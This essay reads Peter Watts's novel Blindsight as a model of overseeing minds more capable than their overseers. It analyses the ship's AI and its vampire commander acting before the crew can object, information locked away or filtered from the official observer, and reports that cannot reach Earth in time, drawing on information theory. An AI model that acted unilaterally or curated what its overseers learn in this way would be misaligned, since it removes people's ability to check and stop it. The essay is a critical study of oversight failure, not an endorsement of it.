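# Blindsight's synthesist and ship's AI as models of human oversight

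## The novel, its ship and its crew

Peter Watts's *Blindsight* (Tor, 2006) is a science fiction novel about a ship's crew sent from Earth to meet an alien intelligence. Watts, a Canadian marine biologist, offers the full text free on his website. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Watts, Peter* rates the novel as perhaps his most impressive single work and treats it mainly as a first-contact story with a bleak idea about consciousness at its centre.

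The novel is also about supervision. Nearly everyone aboard works beside or under a mind they cannot follow, and the narrator's job is to explain those minds to people on Earth who can follow them even less. This makes the book a detailed model of a problem people now have with artificial intelligence, which is how to oversee a system more capable than its overseers. Oversight here means being able to find out what a system is doing, judge it, and change or stop it. Oversight is nominal when a person has the authority to approve or stop a system but lacks the knowledge, time or power to use that authority.

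### The story

On 13 February 2082, 65,536 alien probes appear over Earth in an even grid and burn up together, apparently photographing the whole planet as they do. Astronomers later trace a radio signal to a comet beyond Neptune. Two waves of robot probes go to investigate, followed by a ship, *Theseus*, with its crew in deathlike hibernation. The comet, probably a decoy, destroys itself as the robots close in. *Theseus* changes course while the crew sleep. They wake almost five years late, over half a light year from home, near a dark body ten times as massive as Jupiter. An artefact thirty kilometres across orbits the body. It hails them in fluent English, calls itself Rorschach and warns them off.

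The ship's linguist concludes that whatever is talking does not understand its own words. The commander sends the crew inside anyway. Each trip exposes them to a lethal dose of radiation, and the ship's machines repair the damage afterwards. The magnetic fields also make them hallucinate. One crew member dies inside. The crew find many-armed creatures, which they name scramblers, and they kill one and capture two.

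According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the scramblers belong to a collective intelligence that is fast and efficient because it lacks consciousness. To such a species, the chatter of self-aware humans is a dangerous contagion, and the aliens' final message is "Shut up." The expedition's only survivor is Siri Keeton, the narrator, who tells the story from a hibernation pod during the slow fall back to Earth, which he hints has met some bad end of its own. In the sequel, *Echopraxia* (2014), Watts raises the possibility that aliens fabricated Siri's account to manipulate whoever receives it.

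### The crew

*Theseus* carries no navigators or engineers because machines do that work better. It carries people because nobody had yet perfected software for first contact. Most of them are specialists whom surgeons or geneticists have altered for their work. The book's slang for such specialists is the "bleeding edge", and a person without major mental enhancement is a "baseline".

Isaac Szpindel is the biologist, there to study the aliens. His senses run through laboratory instruments, so he hears X-rays and tastes blood results, but as a result he can barely feel his own fingertips. After a reflected laser beam kills him inside Rorschach, his frozen substitute, Robert Cunningham, takes over. Susan James is the linguist, there to talk to the aliens. She has had her brain surgically partitioned to house four complete personalities, known to their crewmates as the Gang of Four: Susan herself,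 the gentle Michelle, the abrasive Sascha and the taciturn Cruncher. Together they decode Rorschach's first signal in under three minutes. Major Amanda Bates is there to fight if necessary. She commands armed robots called "grunts", which the ship's factory builds as she needs them.

Jukka Sarasti, the mission's commander, is a vampire. Watts's vampires are a human-like species that preyed on humans and died out in prehistory. People brought them back through genetic engineering to use their intelligence. A vampire can hold several views of a problem in mind at once and see immediately what a human has to work out in steps. Bates estimates that the rest of the crew are about a hundred IQ points short of understanding Sarasti's answers. He is also the only crew member without a frozen replacement on board.

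The ship itself runs under an AI that the crew call the Captain.

Siri had epilepsy as a child, and surgeons removed half his brain to cure it. He grew up working out other people from their behaviour, and made a profession of it. As a synthesist, he turns specialists' work into reports that ordinary people can use, without understanding the content himself.

### Who answers to whom

On paper, Sarasti commands the ship under Mission Control, the authority on Earth that sent it. Bates, James and the biologist each advise him within a field, and only Bates has subordinates, the grunts. Siri is outside this chain of command. He is supposed to take no part in decisions, and he reports home on everybody, including Sarasti. Szpindel calls him "commissar", after the political officers who kept watch on Soviet commanders for the party. Siri notes that the joke is friendly but also more than a joke.

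The Captain, the ship's AI, is officially part of the ship's equipment. It speaks only to Sarasti, whose title is "official intermediary", and the crew call it Captain because he does. When Sarasti gives an order, nobody else can tell how much of it came from him. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the ship as "under the command of an AI, whose nature is also suspect", but the crew would not have described the chain of command that way when they set out.

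Distance further weakens the formal chain of command. A signal takes seven months to reach Earth, and a reply takes seven more. When Sarasti orders Siri into Rorschach, against the rules of Siri's profession, Siri protests, and Bates points out that he can hardly wait fourteen months to hear from his bosses. The crew cannot overrule their commander on the spot either. "We don't vote here," Sarasti tells them when James and Szpindel argue over the plan.

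Siri wakes to find the ship in the wrong part of space. He can easily retrace its path because the navigation record is open to everyone, but the communication logs are locked. He wonders whether Mission Control, Sarasti or the ship locked them, and has no way to find out. The organisation chart doesn't help him, because it shows only who was entitled to make the decision.

### What an overseer may have

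The word "oversight" often covers three abilities, and a person can have any of them without the others. *Understanding* is the ability to follow the reasoning behind a decision well enough to explain why the system chose it over the alternatives and roughly what it would do if circumstances changed. *Verification* is establishing, by any method, that an answer is correct. For example, someone who has no idea how to factor 8,051 can confirm in a minute that it is 83 times 97 by multiplying the two numbers. The *power to stop* requires the right to refuse, a means of making the refusal effective, and enough time to use it.

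Explaining why his profession exists, Siri says that when people build minds greater than their own, "you can't understand their analysis and you can't verify their answers". Watts has him treat these as separate losses. People can then either take the answers on faith or hire a synthesist.

An early scene separates all three. *Theseus* is falling towards the dark planet when the main engine fires without warning. Someone asks who ordered it, and Sarasti says he did. Only then does he show the crew his reasons. He and the Captain have plotted the debris around the planet and found that some of it moves as though something invisible were pulling it in. A streak of light across the clouds also has a nine-kilometre section slightly out of line, as if seen through a flaw in a window pane. Siri has implants to help him with this kind of analysis, but he still struggles to reach the conclusion.

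The crew could not have reached the Captain's conclusion themselves, but they can confirm it. The object's camouflage works only along the line of sight to the ship, so they scatter mirrors on wide paths to look at it from the side, and soon everyone can see Rorschach. Although nobody in the scene remarks on it, the Captain assembles this picture from the mirrors' glints, so the crew are checking one piece of the machine's work against another.

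The engine fires before anyone hears a reason, so the crew has no chance to stop it beforehand. Sascha suggests that a hidden object thirty kilometres wide might call for a little more caution. Szpindel replies that if they could second-guess vampires, they wouldn't need vampires, and the ship continues.

Szpindel's joke contains a serious argument. A crew that insists on following every step of a better mind's reasoning loses whatever that mind could have added, which was the reason for bringing it. This argument counts against demanding full understanding, but much less against checking results where possible or keeping the ability to stop the mind from acting.

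Seeing, checking and stopping cannot replace one another. Seeing Rorschach proved that it was there but left open whether flying straight at it was wise. A check settles only the question someone has asked, and Sarasti had chosen the question. If the crew had been able to cut the engine but not to judge the course, they would have stopped good decisions about as often as bad ones.

Mission Control does worst of all, despite its rank. It depends on Siri for its understanding, its only instruments at Rorschach are those on the ship it is supposed to supervise, and an order to halt would arrive fourteen months after the event that prompted it.

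### What a story can serve for

Watts invented all of this, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, described this problem in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He reports that more than half the time, people responded to any mention of advanced AI by bringing up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the phrase to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003 and defines the error as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements "invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction". Selecting events because they make a good story does as much damage as inventing them. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, because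 they would be no fun to watch, though that outcome may be much more likely than a heroic victory over robots.

Yudkowsky's main argument is that each detail a novelist adds makes a story more vivid but less likely as a whole. A forecaster can spread belief over many outcomes and admit to not knowing, but a novelist has to pick one at every step. If *Blindsight* depended on five independent details, each with a one in ten chance of coming true, the chance of all five would be one in 100,000. He measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. Establishing a scenario as specific as *The Matrix* might take a hundred bits, nearly all of them needed just to single it out as worth discussing. Someone who starts by asking whether it will come true is doing so without that evidence.

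People who know that fiction is not evidence can still argue from it. Yudkowsky recalls a discussion in which somebody cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel to show that linking brains to computers would not add much intelligence. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that the character was not real.

A reader could easily make the same mistake with Sarasti and conclude that a crew does well to obey a mind it cannot follow. He is right about the hidden artefact and right that something unseen was beside James in the tunnel. Even Siri, who dislikes him, concedes that he has mostly been right. But Sarasti is right because Watts wrote him that way, so his record is not evidence of how often superior minds err. The same would be true if Watts had made him wrong every time.

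A good but limited reply to Yudkowsky is that a single coherent counterexample can refute a claim that something must happen or can't happen, even if the counterexample is improbable. Suppose someone assumes that a mission is under control as long as every officer answers to a superior and the last superior answers to Earth. *Theseus* meets that condition, but Earth still cannot intervene in time. If the steps in this scenario hold up, the assumption is false as stated, however unlikely we are to meet aliens.

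The steps of the argument have to hold up without the novel's inventions. The fourteen-month wait follows from distance and the speed of light, and would be the same with a human in Sarasti's place. But Watts stipulates that Sarasti can't explain himself. Engineers might build a system that explains itself well, or one whose results people can check easily, so a reader who mistakes the stipulation for a finding has let a novelist settle one of the main questions in advance. Yudkowsky had this in mind when he wrote that remembered fictions "rush in and do your thinking for you".

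He does allow that a novel can be evidence in one way. An author's choices may reflect what the author expects, and they then deserve as much weight as that person's forecast. Watts trained as a marine biologist, so his choices about the scramblers probably deserve more weight than his choices about the chain of command.

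## How the synthesist translates what he does not understand

Early in the novel, Siri Keeton gives a history of his profession that he isn't proud of. He says his forerunners served rulers by softening unpleasant truths or inflating imaginary enemies, and seldom made anything clearer. The work changed when people began asking questions whose answers were too complex for a human mind to hold. To answer them, people created specialists whose surgery left them brilliant but very hard to talk to, and computers that designed their own successors until the messages coming back read like dementia. Synthesists sold their services to customers who would not take such answers on faith.

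Siri uses the word "flatten" for what he does, comparing it to squashing a tesseract into two dimensions and a Klein bottle into three. A tesseract is the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. A drawing of one gets most of the lengths and angles wrong but can still show correctly which corners connect. A Klein bottle is a closed surface with no separate inside and outside. In three dimensions it has to pass through itself, so a glass model shows a crossing that the real surface doesn't have. Flattening can therefore add false features as well as lose true ones. Siri knows this and calls the work an "honorable twisting of the truth", hoping he hasn't broken anything the structure needs to stand.

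Siri describes his clients as "powerful know-nothings interested only in market share". The specialists whose work he simplifies for them may call him a mole or a chaperone. Seliger (2016) quotes the job description in *My Amazon review of Peter Watts's Blindsight* to show how odd Siri's world is. Arguably the oddest thing about the job is its premise that a person can do it without understanding the work.

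### From a twitch to a report

Siri starts by watching how the crew move. When they come out of hibernation, they are so wasted that they look alike, down to the colour of their hair, but he never confuses them because their movements differ. He sees Susan James's personalities change over in a flutter of her eyelid, and Isaac Szpindel's distrust of Major Bates in one corner of the biologist's smile. He also hides in an airlock to overhear private conversations, reads whatever the crew put on ConSensus (the ship's shared data system), and asks questions. He has to question Bates because she confides in nobody. She says she thought people like him could simply read the signs, and he answers that every bit helps.

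Siri then looks for the pattern in what he has collected, which the novel calls its topology. In mathematics, topology is the study of the properties a shape keeps when it is bent or stretched without tearing, such as its number of holes. Watts uses the word more loosely, for the pattern of a person's behaviour or of a body of data, regardless of what any of it means. Siri studies how systems behave at their surfaces and infers the machinery underneath. For instance, he asks Bates whether she accepts James's argument that humans and aliens have nothing to fight over. She says it makes sense, but he concludes from the way she says it that she doesn't believe it at all.

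Siri next does what he calls rotating or transforming the information, the step the book describes in the least detail. The closest it comes to a worked example involves Robert Cunningham, Szpindel's replacement. Sarasti calls Cunningham to his quarters, and afterwards Cunningham looks at James strangely. Siri checks the logs and finds that someone opened James's medical file at about that time. He calls up her results and lets the shapes bounce between the two halves of his head, one brain and the other largely implants. Part of him fixes on her raised level of oxytocin, a hormone the story connects with trust. He arrives at an 82 percent chance that James has become too trusting for Sarasti's liking. Siri has no idea how he knows this, and adds that he never does.

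Finally, Siri writes Mission Control a stream of synopses, which Szpindel calls postcards to posterity. Siri says that one part of his mind produces them while another looks on without understanding, and that neither can trace where the insights come from.

Much of the content of these reports is about the specialists, and only indirectly about their findings. Bates suggests that the synthesist should be simplifying Sarasti or Szpindel instead of her. He replies that he is, because analysing Sarasti without her would be like calculating acceleration while ignoring mass. He adds that nobody can see a system well from inside it and that he stands outside, though he soon loses that position.

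Watching experts is a sensible way to learn from them. A patient who can't read a medical scan may still learn a lot from the radiologist's face, provided the radiologist is right and the patient can read the expression. Siri finds Sarasti hard to read from the day they meet. He says the same signs would indicate a murderer in a human but only a predator in a vampire. The Captain, the ship's AI, has no face to read. The method therefore works best on the humans aboard, whom people on Earth could come closest to understanding without help.

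Siri can't always read his crewmates either. Cunningham gave up much of his brain's ordinary sensory equipment so that he could perceive through laboratory instruments, and while he works, his attention is in the sensors and mechanical arms. Siri watches his body for months and learns almost nothing. Only when Sarasti has the implants switched off, and Cunningham must push buttons like everybody else, can Siri suddenly read him. Siri then realises that half of the behaviour he needed had been going on in the equipment along the walls, where he never thought to look.

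Siri blames his misreading of Cunningham on a bad assumption about where Cunningham's surface was. That mistake is evidence against his whole account of the job, because he claims to need only the outside of a system. To find Cunningham's outside, he needed to know what Cunningham's implants did, which is the kind of knowledge he says he can do without.

### The man in the room

Chelsea, a former brain editor whom Siri dated on Earth, asks him how he can translate something he doesn't understand. He answers with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room and receives slips of paper covered in Chinese characters through a slot. He has a huge file of characters and a rulebook, in his own language, that tells him which characters to send back based only on the shapes of the ones he receives. If the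 rules are good enough, people outside will believe that somebody in the room speaks Chinese. Searle argued that the man understands no Chinese, and that a computer running the same rules has nothing the man lacks, so following a program can't be enough for understanding.

Classics of Science Fiction's *Blindsight by Peter Watts* (2026) treats Searle's Chinese room as the basis of the novel's main hypothesis, and says Searle was arguing against the idea that a computer able to do everything a human can would also be self-aware. That reading fits the aliens, but the narrower question about understanding matters more for Siri's job, because a client who wants a sound report needn't care whether anything conscious produced it.

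Siri thinks Searle's Chinese room argument is a fallacy, yet he tells Chelsea that he is such a room, with some qualifications. The comparison covers only part of his job, and only in principle. He also carries messages between two parties instead of holding a conversation, so his input is in Cantonese, so to speak, and his output is in German. Chelsea says Searle was right, then, since Siri understands neither language. Siri replies that the system as a whole understands, and that nobody expects a single neuron to know English.

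Philosophers call this the systems reply. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and the files and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that his head would then contain a second understanding that he has no access to. This might otherwise sound desperate, but it fits Siri's description of himself, in which one part of his mind writes the reports while another watches and understands nothing.

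Chelsea isn't convinced, and Siri changes the subject before her questions become personal. But even if he is right that the whole system understands, this is little help to whoever has to act on his reports. Mission Control is outside the room and sees only its output. It can question Siri, but by his own account that is like questioning a neuron. It can also ask the whole system to justify the 82 percent, and it would probably get a fluent answer. But Siri can't trace where the estimate came from, so any explanation he gave would be another product of the same hidden process rather than a record of how he reached the estimate.

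A client could judge Siri by his track record. If about 82 of a hundred estimates he put at around 82 percent came true, the client would have some reason to trust his numbers, whether or not anyone understood them. But it can be hard to check whether an estimate came true. Whether James has become "too trusting for Sarasti's liking", for example, depends on the vampire's private opinion. On the next trip into Rorschach, Sarasti has every one of her personalities sedated except Sascha, which fits the estimate. It also fits the reason Siri is given, that Sascha resists Rorschach's influence better than the others by some criterion he never understands. An observer on the spot can't tell whether the estimate was right, and Mission Control would have even less evidence.

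James and her other personalities find a better test when they suspect that Rorschach, which has been chatting in good English for hours, is itself a Chinese Room. They send it sentences with several possible meanings, such as one about cousins who "lie about the family tree", and then one with an invented word. A listener who understood them would ask what they meant. Rorschach asks a follow-up question as if nothing were wrong, and later makes a bland remark about the speaker's father. Sascha answers with an obscene insult and tells the others that Rorschach doesn't understand what anyone is saying, including what it says itself.

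One could test a synthesist the same way, by slipping deliberate nonsense in among the findings to see whether his report treats it as if it made sense. Failing would be informative, but passing wouldn't prove much, since a good enough rulebook can include rules for spotting nonsense. The larger problem is that the client couldn't write the nonsense alone. James could trap Rorschach because she knew English far better than it did, but a client who can't read the specialists' work can't fake it either, and would have to ask one of them for help.

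### Translating a shape without its content

Siri tells Bates, "Understanding the shapes is enough." He believes that patterns carry an intelligence of their own, and that if someone manipulates the topology correctly, the content follows.

This is true of some kinds of translation. A telegraph clerk can send a message in Morse code without knowing the language it is written in. A compression program can shrink a text file to half its size and later restore every letter, whatever the text says. The content survives because each possible original has its own coded version, so anyone with the code can reverse the process. Siri, unlike the clerk, has to leave things out. No one could reconstruct Szpindel's data from one of his reports, and anyone who could use the reconstructed data wouldn't need the report.

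In practice Siri learns much of the content by asking the specialists. Szpindel shows him a graph with peaks that rise and fall. The ConSensus captions give only wavelengths, so Siri has to ask what he is looking at. Szpindel explains that the alien machines are releasing complex organic chemicals into the planet's atmosphere. Cunningham is less obliging. When Siri asks how the scramblers can be so active without oxygen, Cunningham says that they're sprinting. "Rotate that if you can," Siri imagines him thinking. Siri can't, so Cunningham has to explain that the creatures make their chemical fuel very slowly and efficiently, build up a store while they lie dormant, and burn it off in bursts.

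Before this, Siri asks Cunningham to summarize his findings, because what a specialist thinks important can be as vital as the data. He is flattering Cunningham, but he also has a point. It is hard to reconcile with what he told Bates, because someone who needed only the shapes could work out for himself which parts were important.

The strongest case against his claim is the scramblers' language. The crew discover that two captives are tapping to each other through the wall between their cages. They recover every tick, but Siri remarks that "you can't decipher a code without some idea of content". So James supplies some. She shows one captive a shape and gives the other a menu of shapes, and both suffer until the second picks the shape the first one saw. When it picks correctly, she knows at least part of what they must have communicated. She has the complete signal, part of the meaning,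 and the best linguistic software aboard, and she still can't find the pattern. She eventually gives up on their language and settles for a crude pidgin of icons for things both sides can point at.

Siri could answer that scramblers are aliens, while his own subjects are human or nearly so. He shares a planet, a body plan and several languages with them, and ConSensus will define any word he doesn't know. These advantages may well be why his method works as often as it does. But they also mean he has always had some knowledge of content to draw on, so calling himself a Chinese Room leaves out much of what he brings to the job.

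### Which errors matter

Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, sets a limit on what any translator can do. Call the fact of interest X, the specialists' findings Y and the synthesist's report Z. The *mutual information* between two of these, written I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. If Siri writes his report from the findings alone, then Z depends on X only by way of Y, and the *data processing inequality* applies:

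I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

In words, the report can't contain more information about the fact than the findings did. The proof is short. Take everything that the findings and the report together reveal about X, and split it up in two different orders:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The upright bar means "for someone who already knows". A person who already has the findings learns nothing more about X from a report based only on them, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right, I(X;Y|Z), can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't be larger than I(X;Y). The difference between them is I(X;Y|Z), which is what a reader could still learn about X from the findings after finishing the report.

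Synthesis can still be useful, because the inequality measures only information, not the effort needed to work it out. The number 8,051 already determines its two prime factors, so telling someone that they are 83 and 97 adds no information in this sense, but it saves work. Similarly, a report that has lost most of the information can still help a reader much more than the original would, if the reader could not have understood the original. Legibility, AI researchers' term for how easily a weaker reader can follow and check a piece of reasoning, has to be measured separately.

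The inequality also assumes that the findings are Siri's only input, but he watches the crew too. If B stands for their behaviour, the limit on his report rises to I(X;Y,B), the information in the findings and the behaviour together. The sensor data doesn't include Bates's disbelief. If her military judgement is sound, a report that includes her disbelief can give Mission Control information that the whole of ConSensus could not. I think this is the best argument for employing him, and it doesn't depend on his rotating shapes.

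Shannon also worked out how short a message can be when the receiver will put up with some error. This part of the subject, *rate-distortion theory*, starts from a distortion function d(y,z), which is in effect a table of penalties. It lists how bad it is to report z when the true finding was y. Once somebody has supplied the table and set a ceiling D on the average penalty, the theory gives R(D), the smallest number of bits per finding that can keep within the ceiling:

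R(D) = the minimum of I(Y;Z), over all ways of writing reports whose average penalty is at most D

Someone has to decide which errors matter, because the mathematics does not supply the entries in the table. Until then, no one can say whether a short report is good.

Much depends on that decision. For example, suppose the crew may reach any of four equally likely findings about Rorschach.

| Finding | Is it hostile? | Is it still growing? |
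|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes |
| B | No | No |
| C | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | No |

Identifying one finding among four takes two bits. Siri's report has room for only one bit, so he must sort the findings into two groups and say only which group contains the true one.

If he groups A with B and C with D, the reader learns for certain from his single bit whether there is danger. If he groups A with C and B with D, the reader learns only whether Rorschach is still growing. A reader who thought the chance of danger was one in two before opening this second report will still think so afterwards, whichever message it contains.

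Yet both reports are true, and each is one bit long and carries one bit of information about the finding. An auditor who checked them for accuracy and length would pass both.

Four findings can be divided into pairs in three ways, and the third, A with D and B with C, also loses everything about danger. A translator who chose a pairing at random would keep the warning one time in three. Studying the pattern more closely wouldn't improve those odds, because swapping the table's two column headings leaves the same four combinations of yes and no, so the pattern gives no reason to prefer one column to the other. Siri has to know that one of the columns is about being attacked in order to choose between them.

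Even then, the choice depends on what the reader has to decide. Szpindel and Bates argue over whether to hold back and study Rorschach longer, and Szpindel objects that it may become invulnerable while they wait. Someone trying to settle that argument might want the report about Rorschach's growth first.

A translator who doesn't know what matters can go wrong even by passing on as much information as possible. In a version of the example where only D is dangerous, reporting "D" or "not D" tells the reader everything about the danger, but it carries only about 0.81 bits about which finding is true, because "not D" is much more likely than "D". Reporting "A or B" or "C or D" carries a full bit about the finding but only about 0.31 bits about the danger, because a reader who hears "C or D" can't tell which is true. A translator who chose the report with the most information overall would pick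 the second, which tells the reader less about the danger.

Neither Mission Control nor the specialists are well placed to tell Siri how much each kind of translation error matters. Mission Control knows what it fears, but it can't say in advance which findings should alarm it, because it doesn't know what they will be or what they would mean. The specialists know what their findings mean, but several of them resent having to explain. Siri works between the two groups and claims he doesn't need to understand the content at all. In practice, he must be constantly choosing which errors matter, by a process he can't inspect.

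### The reader in the baseline's place

Shortly after Szpindel's death, Siri mentions in passing that the crew never really talked the way he has shown. They mix half a dozen languages, use private idioms, and often make do with grunts and gestures, so their actual words would be gibberish to a baseline reader. He says he has been giving their meaning instead, and how much of it gets through depends on what the reader can cope with. He keeps a few of their habits, such as Sarasti's avoidance of the past tense. The only crew member he trusts to speak for herself is Susan James, who fits her words to whoever is listening.

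The dialogue that the reader has so far taken for a transcript turns out to be Siri's version of what the crew conveyed. Szpindel's joke that nobody would need vampires if they could second-guess them is Siri's wording of something Szpindel expressed, perhaps partly with a shrug. Every argument among the crew over whether to go on is also Siri's version, except for what James says as herself.

The aside also casts doubt on whether readers can check Siri's interpretations against the dialogue. He often quotes a line of speech and then explains what the speaker really meant. When Bates remarks that nobody has fired on them yet, for example, Siri adds that this means she doesn't believe the reassuring theory for a second. If the quoted words are his too, comparing them with his interpretation shows only whether his account is consistent, not whether he understood the speaker.

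Watts puts the reader in the same position as Mission Control. Both depend on Siri, the narrator, who decides how much they can take in and doesn't tell them what limit he set. In an engineered data compression system, the designer of the receiver knows what the sender was allowed to discard, but Siri's readers don't, and they know he discards anything only because he mentions it.

I don't think the passage makes him a liar. He volunteers that he translated the dialogue, and he had a good reason, since most people couldn't have understood a faithful transcript in six languages. But readers who now distrust his version can't undo the translation, because they have no other version to read.

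### What sort of translator he is

Critics have mostly accepted Siri's account of himself. *Network Ecologies*, an online academic publication, calls him an "anti-specialist" in a "PR-cum-translator position", who watches the patterns of specialised information without interfering and packages them for people on Earth. It attributes his fitness for the job to the childhood operation that removed half his brain, after which he became a Chinese Room. Kara.Reviews says, a little more cautiously, that Siri considers himself more a Chinese Room than a functional individual, and cites his awkward relationship with Chelsea as evidence.

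Two people who know Siri well disagree about comparing him to a Chinese Room. Chelsea comes to think the comparison flatters him. According to Siri, she says she would prefer a real Chinese Room because it would have better comprehension. His childhood friend Robert Paglino, known as Pag, thinks the comparison underrates him. Pag describes patients who lost all sense of where their limbs were and taught themselves to walk again by watching their legs. He says Siri has rebuilt empathy in the same way, almost from scratch. When Siri protests that he only watches what people do and then imagines what would make them do it, Pag replies that this sounds like empathy to him.

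I think Pag has the better argument. The man in Searle's room matches shapes without imagining anything about whoever wrote them, and he would do the same if a machine had written them. Siri builds a picture of what Bates wants and fears, and even if it is wrong, he could use it to answer new questions about her. He has no comparable picture of scrambler biochemistry, which is why he failed with "sprinting". A client has more reason to trust him about what the crew believe than about whether they are right.

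Siri worries less about whether he understands than about what the "PR" in *Network Ecologies*' description suggests. He says he can recite the usual defence of synthesis in his sleep, but he still isn't sure of it. Synthesis may be "some grand consensual con" in which the victims take part along with the tricksters. In that case, people don't want to admit that the things they have made are beyond them, so they employ a kind of priest who claims to read the signs. They are comfortable having him around because he is only Siri and threatens nobody.

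Such a con could last a long time because the clients feel informed, the specialists are mostly left alone, and the synthesist has a job in a world where few people do. None of them has much reason to run the kind of test James ran on Rorschach. Reading the reports wouldn't expose the con either, since a fluent summary that lost the one important point would read as well as one that kept it.

Siri does have some successes. He sees what James's personalities are working towards before they are sure of it themselves, and when Szpindel finally says "Chinese Room", Siri privately thinks it took them long enough. But these accounts are his own, and he wrote them afterwards. They are also successes at reading people, and none of them shows that anyone on Earth would have made a worse decision without him.

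As Bates inspects her new armed robots by eye on their way out of the ship's factory, she wonders aloud whether software could do Siri's job. He answers that software can do many things, and that people have chosen to do some of them themselves. He gives her visual inspections as an example, and she concedes the point. A few minutes earlier, he had thought that the inspections were perhaps a ritual, and that she could see nothing the most basic diagnostic would miss.

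## How the mission changes the translator and his reports

The first rule of Siri's profession is that an observer must stay outside the system he observes. While Major Bates inspects her robots, he tells her that he doesn't interfere or take part in decisions or research, and that he asks questions only because more information improves his analysis. When Bates points out that he is interacting with her right now, he replies that he is doing so only as an observer, and that one can approach perfection even if nobody attains it.

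The rule has two sensible purposes. Someone who helped make a decision will want to defend it afterwards, so his report on it is less reliable. And if Siri's presence changes how the crew behave, he can't tell how much of what he sees is his own doing. Yet he has just told Bates that every part of a system affects every other part, and he lives in the same few rooms as the people he reports on. Network Ecologies' *On Peter Watts’ Blindsight* says the novel illustrates "the ambiguity of real nodal placement", roughly the difficulty of saying where in a network somebody really is. Siri's role places him between the ship and Earth, but he is also among the crew, who meet him in the galley.

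### What the rule costs

Siri hides from people to avoid influencing them, and this may keep him from reporting his best observation. While spying on Szpindel and Michelle from the darkened bridge, he glimpses something with arms squirming out of sight, and he runs. Later he wakes in his hibernation pod and sees a grey, many-jointed limb hanging over him. He tells Szpindel, who blames Rorschach's magnetic fields. Siri doesn't mention the earlier sighting, which happened before anyone had been inside Rorschach, because he would have to say where he was.

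Nobody aboard had seen a scrambler yet. Cunningham later goes through Szpindel's records and notices that Siri's phantoms had about the right size and body plan. He thinks some unconscious part of Siri's mind had worked out the inhabitants' shape from Rorschach's architecture, and could pass the answer on only as a picture. If so, Siri already had a useful description of the aliens, but he never reported it as a finding. He had been trained to believe that he did no research, so he didn't recognise the result as research. He also couldn't describe it fully without admitting to eavesdropping.

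The concealment didn't work. Szpindel knew about the spying and kept quiet. Cunningham asks Siri whether he thought the official observer was exempt from observation, and bets that Siri never again caught that pair alone together. Much later, Siri wonders whether his methods ever worked on Szpindel. Perhaps Szpindel saw through him, liked him anyway and let Siri read him as a favour.

The others are less kind to Siri. Cunningham asks why he keeps "writing home to our masters", and suggests that he may be answering to a second ship much closer than Earth. Siri says nobody has told him of one. When Siri offers sympathy to James's personalities after Szpindel's death, Cruncher tells him that he cares about nobody and just wants what they know for his reports. Szpindel's nickname for him, "commissar", began half as a joke, but people guard their words around Siri much as they would around a real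 commissar, so his reports describe a crew that knows somebody is writing about it.

### From observer to decoy

Sarasti ends Siri's separate status with one order, telling him that on Earth he's a synthesist, but "Here you're mass." Siri had used the same word when he told Bates that leaving her out of his analysis would be like ignoring mass.

He works out for himself that one reason for the order is to use him as a decoy. Three valuable people are going into Rorschach, and adding him gives an attacker a one-in-four chance of hitting the one the mission can spare. That chance rises to one in three as the parties get smaller, and to one in two when he and Bates chase a scrambler down a tunnel by themselves.

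Siri tries to keep to the rule even inside Rorschach. He does what people tell him and no more, makes no suggestions that might affect an important decision, and models himself on one of Bates's robots. He thinks he mostly succeeds.

Then James tells Siri that she has tried everything she can think of to get the two captive scramblers to respond. He asks about "negative reinforcement". Sascha immediately points out that he has made a suggestion, and Siri says he was only listing what people had tried. When Sarasti later orders James's painful language tests on the captives, Siri admits that he was the first to say the idea aloud. After that, he can't honestly report on the interrogation as something he only witnessed.

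Perhaps Sarasti would have thought of it without him. But the episode shows that the rule offers little protection once the observer is present, because a question from Siri can act as a proposal, whatever he calls it.

### Where the reports stop

During the trips into Rorschach, Siri keeps writing his synopses on schedule, but they pile up unsent in the ship's transmission stack because interference around Rorschach blocks any signal to Earth. He gives this only two sentences before carrying on, although reporting to Earth is the one task that justifies his place aboard and his synopses have become a kind of diary.

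A clear signal wouldn't have helped the crew much. Cunningham tells Siri that the game will be over long before anyone at home knows it has started. Sarasti later announces that they have fifteen days before Rorschach becomes too strong to fight. A reply from Earth would take fourteen months, about twenty-eight times as long, and Rorschach attacks nine days early.

Reports could still have helped Earth prepare, and a few evidently arrived. Years later, Siri supposes that somebody may have leaked his messages about Rorschach, or that people drew their own conclusions when the messages stopped. Regular reports have the advantage that a missing one is also informative. But the reports stopped reaching Earth while the crew were alive and still arguing about what to do. Mission Control could not have known whether the cause was radio noise, the crew's death, or the commander's decision to stop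 reporting.

The channel also fails where information enters it. For days the crew have been discussing whether the scramblers are intelligent without being conscious. Sarasti has ordered them not to raise the subject with Siri, on the grounds that Siri would resist it "unless it was handled properly". He has also ordered Cunningham to answer Siri's other questions, so Sarasti controls both what the crew tell Siri and what they withhold.

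This failure is worse than the static because Siri has no idea that anything is missing from his sources. A person with a stack of unsent messages can at least see them. He believed he could read the crew well enough to notice, and when James tells him the truth, he keeps asking himself how he missed it.

### The lesson in Sarasti's quarters

Sarasti summons Siri to his quarters as "official observer" and shows him the two captive scramblers on a closed circuit. He starts the painful microwaves and makes them repeat puzzles they have already solved. Then he adds oxygen, which is poisonous to them. Siri asks whether this is an execution, reminds himself that he is only there to observe, and does nothing. Sarasti tells him to notice that the scramblers are performing as well as before.

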